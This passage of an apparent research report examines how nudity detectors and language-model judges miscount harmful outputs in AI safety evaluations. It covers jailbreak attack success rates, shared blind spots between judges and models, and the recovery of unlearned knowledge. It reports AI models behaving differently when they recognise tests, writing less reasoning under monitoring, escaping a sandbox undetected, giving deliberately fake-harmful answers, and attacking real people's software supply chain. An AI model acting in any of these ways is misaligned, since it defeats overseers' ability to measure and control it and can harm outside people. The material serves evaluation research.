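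With 300 pictures per model, most of these differences are too small to rank the methods on either detector. NudeNet flagged 9 pictures from ESD and 14 from RECE, which could easily be due to chance. PAIR's lead over ESD on NudeNet, 4 pictures against 9, could also be due to chance. Its lead over RECE on ImageGuard, 8 against 19, is less likely to be, but the PAIR researchers also used ImageGuard to select their training pictures, which may have given their method an advantage on that detector.

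Larger reversals appear between papers. The PAIR paper and *TEA* both attack edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts from Ring-A-Bell. In the PAIR paper, the attack succeeds 67.4% of the time against ESD and 40.0% against SPM. In *TEA*, it succeeds 26.2% of the time against ESD and 91.6% against SPM. A developer choosing the sturdier method would therefore pick SPM after reading the first paper and ESD after reading the second. The detector cannot account for all of this difference, since the percentages suggest that one test used 95 prompts and the other 107, and the edited models may also have differed.

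For comparisons of this size, people could label the pictures themselves instead of using a detector. ImageGuard and NudeNet each scored about 2,100 pictures in total, which one person could review in about six hours at ten seconds per picture. The raters would first have to agree on what counts as nudity, and a second person would have to relabel some of the pictures to catch mistakes. The work is unpleasant, and it would be impractical for the hundreds of thousands of pictures that a claim about very rare failures requires. But it would show which detector was wrong, and for which edited models.

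## Whether error rates hold for language-model judges

A nudity detector looks for something visible, but a language-model judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful, which people can disagree about. Researchers usually report the judge's verdicts as an attack success rate and treat a rate close to zero as evidence that a chatbot no longer gives harmful answers.

### How an attack success rate is produced

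Testers start with a list of harmful requests. An attack rewrites each request, the model responds, and the judge scores the response. Many judges give a score from 1 to 5, so the testers need a cut-off. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), for example, counts any score of at least 3 as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the testers count as successes.

Changing only the cut-off can change the measured rate several-fold. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) got a rate of 4.6% from one set of 1-to-5 scores with a cut-off of 3, but 1.3% when only a 5 counted. A second judge, which scored from 0 to 10, gave rates between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off they tried, because its scores clustered at 0 and 10.

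The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of responses judged. Some attacks, like the IVO search on image generators, make many tries per request and count a single flag as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a request draws a harmful response 1% of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one with a probability of 98%. Similarly, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a judge that wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses will flag at least one of K harmless responses with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K, if its errors are independent. With f at 1% and 392 tries, a model that never produced anything harmful would have a measured attack success rate of 98%.

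Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rate of harmful responses measured with a language-model judge as an estimate of an underlying probability. The two are related through the judge's sensitivity and specificity, as with any detector. In their example, two models each give harmful responses half of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but one model scores 46% and the other 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, the figures are 90% and 30%. A single accuracy figure for the judge would not show this difference, so they ask researchers to report its errors separately for each model and each attack.

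### From the validation set to a new attack

Developers usually check a judge against human labels before they release it. *HarmBench* (2024) describes training a judge, now widely used, from the language model Llama 2. Its accuracy on about 600 human-labelled responses rose steadily over 15 rounds of training. On a different set of responses, *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that this judge agreed with human annotators only 78.3% of the time, partly because it flagged many harmless answers.

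Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, give three reasons why a judge's accuracy may not carry over to new conditions. Attacks can distort a model's wording, new models write in their own styles, and some subjects are harder to judge than others (propaganda, for instance, is often subtler than violence). Better instructions may not solve the problem. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they had learned.

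### Near-chance accuracy on flagged responses

To measure these effects, Schwinn and colleagues put 100 of HarmBench's requests to four models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five attack settings:

- the plain request, sampled repeatedly
- GCG, which adds a string of characters that a program has optimised
- a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the search
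- PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request
- Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters and tries up to 10,000 times

The StrongREJECT judge scored every response, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired annotators for the other 4,272. They counted a response as harmful if it at least partly complied with the request, even if its instructions would not have worked.

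They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma. A different cut-off would not have made JailJudge reliable, because its AUC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64.

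The paper's counts of harmful and harmless responses don't match its percentages. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 responses. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also reports that higher harm scores were rarer. In that case StrongREJECT's precision on these responses was 22%, so nearly four in five of its flags were false alarms. If the labels on the counts are swapped instead, its precision was 78%.

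The judge's precision also varied between attacks. On the smallest model, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it became the least successful once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack. Best-of-N made thousands of tries per request, so it had many chances to produce a harmless response that the judge would flag as harmful.

This is good evidence that published success rates can be too high, but much weaker evidence about how often judges miss harmful responses, which a claim of absence depends on. Schwinn and colleagues did not have the responses that StrongREJECT had not flagged as harmful labelled, because most were refusals or irrelevant and labelling them would have used up the budget. The study therefore cannot show how many of those responses were harmful. Judges probably handle plain refusals well, so their accuracy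 on all responses should be higher than on the more difficult ones that were labelled.

When half of the cases are harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the four judges' near-chance accuracy does not show that they missed many harmful cases. An accuracy of 54% could come from a judge that flags almost everything, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.10, or from one that passes almost everything, with the two figures reversed. The Rogan-Gladen correction would work badly for either judge because it would divide by 0.08.

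Multiplying a success rate by the judge's precision can also mislead a developer who wants to claim absence, because it corrects for false alarms but not for missed cases. Suppose a judge flags 10% of responses with a precision of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.25. The multiplication gives 5%, but the true rate is 20%.

### Misses in fully labelled sets

To count a judge's misses, researchers also need human labels for the responses it didn't flag. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three general chat models on 596 responses from the classifier's validation set, each labelled by three people. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two and the number of harmful responses.

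| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.835 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.810 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.940 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.889 | 3% |

The true rate was about 45%, according to the human labels. A developer who relied on the smallest chat model would have reported 3%, and checking its flags would not have exposed the underestimate, since nearly nine in ten were correct. The three chat models were small, ran in compressed form and used instructions that Gao had not tuned, so their results are weak evidence about the best current judges. But they show that a judge's sensitivity can be very low while its precision stays high.

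The classifier's sensitivity of 0.974 is probably too high. Its developers had used the same responses to track its progress during training. They had also chosen roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, whereas in a test of a fairly safe model nearly all responses are unflagged. Gao's figures imply that about 7 of the 281 unflagged responses, or 2.5%, were harmful. If that share stayed the same, the classifier's sensitivity would be about 0.79 in a test with nine unflagged responses for each flagged one, and about 0.25 in a test with 99.

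Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling all 1,040 responses that two older Llama models gave under the GCG attack. They found 48 harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of these, a sensitivity of 0.56. Llama Guard 3, a judge from Meta, missed 3, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35. The moderation tool also wrongly flagged 45 responses, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs. It therefore flagged 5.6% of all responses, close to the true harmful rate of 4.6%, even though it caught only 13 of the 48 harmful ones.

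Only one person labelled these responses, and some of the misses reflect different definitions of harm. Of the moderation tool's 35 misses, 23 were answers to requests for misinformation, a category the tool does not cover. A developer whose claim was only about weapons could disregard those 23.

Sensitivity can also differ between kinds of dangerous knowledge. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful attacks that people identified in a sample of 600 attempts. The judge missed 11.4% in cybersecurity but 33% in biology. A developer claiming that a model gives no hazardous biological advice should therefore use the biology figure. The true miss rate may be even higher, because the labellers were not subject experts and may have missed some of the same answers.

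### Changes of style and disguised answers

A judge can also miss more harm when only the presentation of a response changes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. When the responses became stories, the miss rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36 for the HarmBench classifier and from 0.50 to 0.70 for ShieldGemma, another judge. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses but raised more false alarms. Bullet points made little difference.

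The rise of 0.24 amounts to 12 of the 50 harmful responses, so its exact size is uncertain. When the researchers added harmless text before and after each harmful response, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, classified every one as harmless. An attacker could make the same change deliberately.

Text that misleads a judge can appear without an attacker, since a model may apologise and then comply. Gao added one sentence of refusal to the start of harmful responses that the judges had correctly flagged. The three chat models used as judges then changed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases, while the HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in 0.4%.

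The largest test of disguised answers is in Chinese. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, gave seven judges about 35,000 responses from four recent models to requests disguised in 21 ways. The judges' sensitivity ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. One judge, PolyGuard, flagged 43% of the harmful responses and 69% of the harmless ones, so a flag from it was evidence that a response was harmless. The hardest cases were acrostics, in which the first characters of the lines spell out the harmful message. When a request asked the model to write one, no judge caught more than 14% of the harmful responses, and the weakest caught 0.7%.

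After 1,000 responses without a flag, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be 1.3% if the judge caught 23% of the harmful responses. If the harmful responses were all acrostics and the judge caught 0.7% of them, the bound would be roughly 45%.

The judges looked much better on plain requests, where most disagreed with the reference labels on less than 8% of responses in each category. But at most 3.4% of any model's responses to plain requests were unsafe, so a judge that passed everything would have disagreed about as rarely. The reference labels are also open to question, because they came mostly from other language models, with experts checking samples, and they follow a broad policy. For example, a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking was labeled unsafe, and a judge that passed it may have applied a narrower definition of harm rather than made a mistake.

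### Different judges on the same responses

Researchers can find unstable results without human labels by running two judges on the same responses. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) did this with Garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses with many kinds of attack. The paper compared Garak's own evaluators, most of which look for keywords or other fixed patterns, with a language-model judge, Grok 4.1, on about 23,000 responses from three models.

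The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 kinds of attack, and on more than half of responses in six of them. For attacks that ask a model to support a false claim, they disagreed on 97% of responses, so the success rate for those attacks depended almost entirely on who or what scored the responses.

Disagreement does not show which judge is wrong, so Erez and colleagues added a third model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. Across the 22 unstable kinds of attack, Grok agreed with the verifier 89% of the time and Garak's own evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time, although Garak's agreed more often on four kinds. The verifier had matched a person's labels on 93% of 200 responses, with 4 misses and 10 false alarms. If it was also wrong on 7% of the responses here, Grok's true accuracy could be from 82% to 96%, which is still clearly better than the likely accuracy of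 Garak's fixed-pattern evaluators.

Such comparisons would not expose a mistake that both judges make. In Schwinn and colleagues' data, nearly all the judges sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. On responses that all the other judges had misclassified, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%, far worse than guessing.

### Where judges do well

Judges often agree closely with people when tested on the responses under study. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 matched two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five errors were false alarms. If about half of those responses were harmful, the absence of misses implies a sensitivity above roughly 0.94 for responses of that kind. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.86 between a Claude model and a person who had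 not seen its verdicts.

These checks are much more useful to a developer than a judge's published accuracy, but they also apply only to the attacks they cover. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that GPT-4o missed no harmful responses in a sample from automated attacks but missed some from long conversations with human attackers.

Testers can also choose requests that are easier to judge. Schwinn and colleagues raised average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 of 100 requests on which the judges did best. Some increase was inevitable, since they selected the requests by accuracy. A claim of absence based on this set would also not cover the harms that judges are worst at recognising.

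They also suggest collecting several flagged responses to each request before counting a success. If a judge's precision is 22% and its errors are independent, one flagged response means a 22% chance that the model really complied, and five mean a 71% chance that it complied at least once. Collecting more responses can also help with misses. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 would miss five harmful responses in a row only 1% of the time if its errors were independent, but they probably aren't if all five responses are in a form that the judge seldom detects.

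Developers can also accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a combination of judges that missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The paper warns against treating the absolute rates from this combined judge as precise, and uses it mainly to compare models. But a developer could use such a judge to support a claim of absence if people reviewed its flags. For every 1,000 harmless responses, the reviewers would have to read about 380 false alarms.

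## What happens when a system is shaped by the detector that judges it

A detector's miss rate can rise even if nobody attacks the model or disguises its answers. When developers use a detector to improve a model, the harmful outputs that remain are mostly those the detector misses.

In *detector-generator collusion*, a detector and the system it judges have or develop a shared blind spot, whether or not anyone intended it. They may have learned from the same data or contain the same component, such as CLIP. A developer may make many versions of a model and keep the one with the best detector score, or train the model directly on the detector's verdicts. The model may also act differently when it recognises a test, so its harmful outputs never reach the detector. AI systems could also coordinate deliberately. Case studies from Anthropic include models that acted to protect another model or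 to influence an evaluation.

### How training lowers sensitivity

Suppose 10 in every 100 outputs are unsafe, and a detector with a sensitivity of 0.9 and no false alarms flags 9 of them. The developer then trains the model until it produces 95% fewer of the unsafe outputs that the detector can flag. That leaves 0.45 of these per 100 outputs, plus the 1 that the detector misses, which the training has not affected, so the true rate is now 1.45%. The detector's sensitivity has dropped to 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or 0.31, although nobody has changed the detector. A developer who still assumes a sensitivity of 0.9 would report a rate of 0.45% ÷ 0.9, or 0.5%, about a third of the true rate.

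| Detectable harm removed | Apparent rate | Corrected with 0.9 | True rate | Actual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.45% | 0.50% | 1.45% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 1.09% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0 |

The correction gets worse as the training gets more thorough. In the last row, the model never sets off the detector, so after checking 1,000 outputs the developer would report an upper bound of 0.33%, even though the true rate is 1%.

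The table assumes that training leaves the undetected harm alone. More generally, if s is the old sensitivity, v is the share of detectable harm that remains and h is the undetectable harm after training as a share of what there was before, then

new sensitivity = s × v ÷ [s × v + (1 − s) × h]

If training removes 95% of both kinds of harm (v = h = 0.05), the sensitivity stays at 0.9 and the old correction is still right. If it removes 95% of the harm the detector can catch but only half of the harm it misses, the sensitivity falls to 0.47. Training can also push h above 1 by changing the form of harmful outputs so that the detector no longer catches them. If a tenth of the outputs that seemed to disappear in the 95% row had only changed form, the true rate would be 2.3% and the sensitivity 0.20. The detector's scores are the same in all these cases, so we cannot tell from them which case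 has occurred.

### Shared data and shared components

A detector and a model may share blind spots before any such training begins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. For 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. In this second set, pairs from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and so did pairs with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. Some wrong answers are tempting,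 so people would probably show some of this agreement too.

Such agreement inflates scores when one of the models is the judge. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions on an exam, a weaker model can answer 60%, and the weaker model fails every question the judge fails. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both fail, the judge marks 12 wrong answers in every 100 as right. It catches only 28 of the model's 40 mistakes and scores the model at 72% instead of 60%. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern in real scores, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

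Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges graded answers in free text. They needed a measure of similarity that would not be high merely because two models are both usually right. The measure they started from is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a similarity of 0.5. (Their own version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account.)

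Nine AI judges graded 39 models on 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to its judge, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects ability, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. One judge from the Qwen family scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model got 51% right and the Qwen model 41%. Among 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, so better judges may share more blind spots with the better models they grade. Both studies used exam questions, and judgments of harm may overlap more or less than exam answers do.

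Image generators and detectors sometimes share a component. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 process prompts with the text half of CLIP-ViT-L/14. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) proposes an erasure method for such generators and uses the same CLIP model to decide whether an erased object still appears in a picture. If CLIP places images of some unusual guns far from the word "gun", an edit based on that word might leave the generator able to produce them, and a detector based on CLIP might miss them.

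The paper's results show no sign that sharing a CLIP model made the detector miss many guns, though they are a weak test. After the researchers erased guns, the detector found them in 4% of pictures from version 1.4 on plain prompts and in none from versions 1.5 and 2.0. Under one attack, the figures were 10%, 2% and 4%, respectively. Version 2.0 reads prompts with a different text encoder, so if sharing CLIP had caused many misses, the detector should have found more guns in version 2.0's pictures. But the percentages are consistent with only 50 prompts per test, and the generators differ in other ways.

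*UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) relies on CLIP even more heavily. It uses a second network to set how strongly the concept is suppressed, based on CLIP's embedding of each prompt. If CLIP fails to associate a prompt with the concept, the concept would therefore be suppressed only weakly. A CLIP-based detector might still recognise the concept in the resulting picture, because it also uses CLIP's image encoder.

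A score computed with CLIP can still reveal damage to a system that uses CLIP. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) tried several ways of editing CLIP's text encoder to remove nudity from generated pictures. One variant cut the share of nude pictures on 931 prompts from 24.8% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score for how well pictures matched ordinary prompts also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187. LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that does not use CLIP, also showed heavy damage. The CLIP score probably revealed the damage because the researchers computed it with an unedited copy of CLIP.

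### Choosing the version with the best score

Erasure methods have settings that someone has to choose. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes using a grid search, which tries a range of values and keeps the best one, to set how strongly its method removes nudity. The best value differed between generators, so some tuning is reasonable. But when a version is chosen for its detector score, that score tends to overstate how well the erasure worked.

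Luck is part of the reason that a version chosen for its low number of flags looks better than it is. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions that would each set off the detector in 2% of pictures, and tests 300 pictures from each. The average version gets six flags, but the best of the 20 has about a 70% chance of getting two or fewer. Testing new pictures from the chosen version would correct this.

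Testing on new pictures does not help if the detector misses a larger share of unsafe pictures from some versions than from others. Suppose version A produces unsafe pictures 2% of the time and the detector catches 90% of them, while version B produces them 3% of the time and the detector catches half. The detector flags 1.8% of A's pictures and 1.5% of B's. The developer picks B, which is worse, and further tests with the same detector will support that choice. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists among its risks that evaluator errors can differ between systems. Since NudeNet often misses nudity in degraded pictures, choosing the lowest NudeNet count can favour settings that damage the model.

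### Training on the detector's verdicts

*AILuminate* also lists the risk that developers will use the evaluator to make training data. A model trained this way may learn the evaluator's mistakes along with its correct verdicts.

An attack used for testing can enter training in a similar way. Ring-A-Bell, an attack on image generators, represents nudity by subtracting the embedding of an ordinary prompt from the embedding of the same prompt with nudity added. Lee, Kim and Hwang used this calculation in one version of their method, which trains the text encoder to move nudity prompts in the opposite direction. They then tested their method against Ring-A-Bell and two other attacks, MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk. A low success rate for Ring-A-Bell is therefore weaker evidence of removal than equally low rates for the other two.

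Training a system with a detector may remove the harm rather than just hide it from that detector. The PAIR erasure method used ImageGuard, but not NudeNet, to help select its training pictures, and the rate of nudity measured by each detector fell by about 95%. If the training had only hidden nudity from ImageGuard, NudeNet should have kept finding it. The nudity was therefore probably gone from most pictures, although nudity that neither detector recognises could remain.

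Goel and colleagues provide more general evidence that a model can learn to avoid its labeller's mistakes. They had small language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, label training data for larger ones with 7 to 9 billion. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, these were the average accuracies:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Small model that supplied the labels | 79.2% |
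| Larger model trained on those labels | 82.5% |
| Larger model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The larger models became more accurate than their labellers. Goel and colleagues then looked at the questions that the labeller got wrong but a larger model trained on correct labels got right. The larger models trained on the flawed labels answered 71.9% of these correctly. If they had copied their labellers, they would have got them all wrong. The gains were greatest where the labeller and the larger model had made different mistakes before training.

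In the formula for sensitivity, this kind of learning would mean an h below 1, because training also removes some of the harm that the detector misses. But the tasks were ordinary language tests, and the larger models could already answer many of the questions. The training also didn't specifically reward outputs that the labeller would misjudge. A developer who repeatedly rewards a model for unflagged answers does reward such outputs, so h could be much higher.

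### Answers that only sound harmful

Models can also cause a detector to overcount harm. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov et al., 2025) found that some leading language models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. Every detector in the study that read only the model's output mistook these answers for harmful ones. More capable models produced more convincing fakes, but the tendency to produce them varied unpredictably, even within model families, with no apparent cause.

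The resulting errors are false alarms, so they make a model look more dangerous than it is. They do not invalidate an upper bound, but they can make an adversarial search fail. A search guided by a judge's scores, such as one that Schwinn and colleagues ran, moves towards answers the judge flags and may stop at an answer that only looks harmful. If experts then reject that answer, the developer records a failed search, even if a longer search would have found a harmful one.

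Linear probes on the models' activations did detect these answers reliably. The researchers checked the probes on questions with verifiable answers and used them to steer the models' behaviour. This supports the internal view, because the probes picked up a difference that the other detectors did not find from the text alone. But if a developer trained a model until such a probe found nothing, the probe could lose sensitivity just as any other detector does.

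### When a system recognises a test

Even a perfect detector finds nothing if a model behaves well only during tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This does not mean that it behaved differently in 96% of cases.

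An audit by Anthropic comes closer to measuring the effect. According to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether, or by how much, this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse.

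Without that estimate, evaluators cannot use the 43% to correct a failure rate. Suppose awareness prevented all misbehaviour in that 43% of transcripts and had no effect in the others. If misbehaviour would otherwise have been equally common in both groups, the audit would show 57% of the true rate, and dividing by 0.57 would correct it. If the 43% included every transcript in which the model would otherwise have misbehaved, the audit would show a rate of zero, and dividing by 0.57 would leave it at zero. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators should allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically, and that game theory can help.

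Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for part of a test can still harm them.

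Newer models did better in tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested caused the improvement. Either could explain the test results, but only better training would give much reason to expect the same improvement in ordinary use.

Models can also respond to monitoring outside formal tests. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. It also describes an AISI experiment in which models tried to escape a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped without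 an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Because it refused in 64% of runs, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The increase may partly reflect greater skill at escaping, but an estimate based on earlier models would still have understated how often this one escaped undetected. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

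### Which remedies restore a valid estimate

Developers can keep one detector out of training and use it only for the final test. Suppose this second detector had a sensitivity of 0.8 before training, and 1.45% of outputs are still unsafe afterwards, as in the earlier example. If it catches 80% of unsafe outputs regardless of whether the first detector catches them, it flags 1.16% of all outputs, and dividing by 0.8 gives the correct 1.45%. If it catches only 20% of the unsafe outputs that the first detector misses, it flags about 0.59%, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.74%, about half the true rate. The held-out detector gives a valid estimate only if its misses are unrelated to the first detector's, which is the same condition that capture-recapture needs.

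The second detector must also be kept out of development. If the developer adjusts the model whenever that detector finds something, the detector becomes another way of selecting the model. This can happen gradually across a field. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ESD, a method that trains a model on its own predictions, and used NudeNet only to count nudity in the results. NudeNet has since become a standard evaluator, so researchers have a reason to prefer methods whose outputs it rarely flags.

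Building the second detector on different data makes shared errors less likely, but a detector from a different company can still make the same errors, as the two models that agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors show. It is better to measure the overlap on harmful cases that people have labelled and choose the detector that catches most of what the first one misses. This check has to be repeated after training, because the remaining harmful cases may be of a different kind.

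Two detectors may also disagree because they define harm differently. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* scores the same pictures with both a vision-language model and either NudeNet or Q16, and warns that some disagreements may come from different thresholds for severity. In the VisualErase study, a check for recognisable anatomy cleared NudeNet's flags. Xiang and colleagues designed that check to favour precision, so it is better suited to dismissing false alarms than to finding misses.

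Fresh human labels are the most dependable remedy because they require no assumption about how the detector's errors have changed. In the worked example, about 10 in every 1,000 unflagged outputs are unsafe after training. If people read 1,000 of these outputs and find 10 unsafe, the estimated share of unsafe outputs among them is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Adding the 0.45% that the detector flagged gives a total close to the true 1.45%. Labels from before training would not work because the model no longer produces the same mixture of outputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge on cases with known answers, and a retrained model counts as a new model that needs its own calibration.

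AISI similarly used cases found by people to check a monitor that detects cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used those cases to estimate how often the monitor missed cheating. It reports the detected attempts as a lower bound, which is appropriate for showing that cheating happens. A developer claiming that cheating is rare would need an upper bound.

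The people who label the outputs must still be able to tell a dangerous answer from a convincing fake, which may take experts. If the model may recognise tests, the outputs must also come from ordinary use, because even perfect labels on test outputs would only show how often the model gives dangerous answers in tests.

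## Whether recovering removed knowledge shows that it was still there

A language model that gives no dangerous answers may still hold dangerous knowledge. Researchers test whether unlearning has removed this knowledge by trying to recover it, and when they succeed, they usually conclude that the model had it all along. But some of these attempts also give the model new information, so it could have learned the recovered answers during the test.

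### What a score at chance can mean

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most common exam for hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Deep Ignorance* took its biology questions from this exam. *The WMDP Benchmark* also introduced RMU, an unlearning method that distorts a model's activations on hazardous text and is meant to leave them unchanged on other text. Developers usually call unlearning successful if the WMDP score falls to about 25%, the level of guessing, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, barely changes. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still measures success with these two exams.

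A score of 25% may mean that the model doesn't know the answers, that it refuses to answer, or that the scoring program can no longer read its replies. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) accepted a reply only if it began with A, B, C or D, and credited every other reply with 25%. Under that rule, a model that produced only gibberish would score the same as one that had lost all its knowledge of biology.

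Their RMU model gave a readable answer only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those answers were right. Counting unreadable answers at the 25% chance rate, its overall score was about 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25%, or 31%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The researchers also checked which of the four letters each model gave the highest probability, regardless of what it wrote. Those scores closely tracked the ones from written answers, so unreadable replies probably did not hide much knowledge overall.

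### Bringing the knowledge back

Irrelevant text is a good way to test whether knowledge remains because it cannot teach a model any biology. When Jang and colleagues put filler text in another language before each biology question, the accuracy of a model unlearned with the ELM method rose from about 30% to 57.3%. Most of the knowledge ELM was supposed to remove must still have been there. The same filler made little difference to models unlearned with seven other methods. Three of those methods had left general ability largely intact. The other four had reduced it, which could partly explain why the filler made little difference to those models.

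Fine-tuning on a few examples can recover removed knowledge where filler text fails. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on five texts from the material it was supposed to retain. Its score on biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. The five texts are unlikely to contain the answers to a third of the biology questions.

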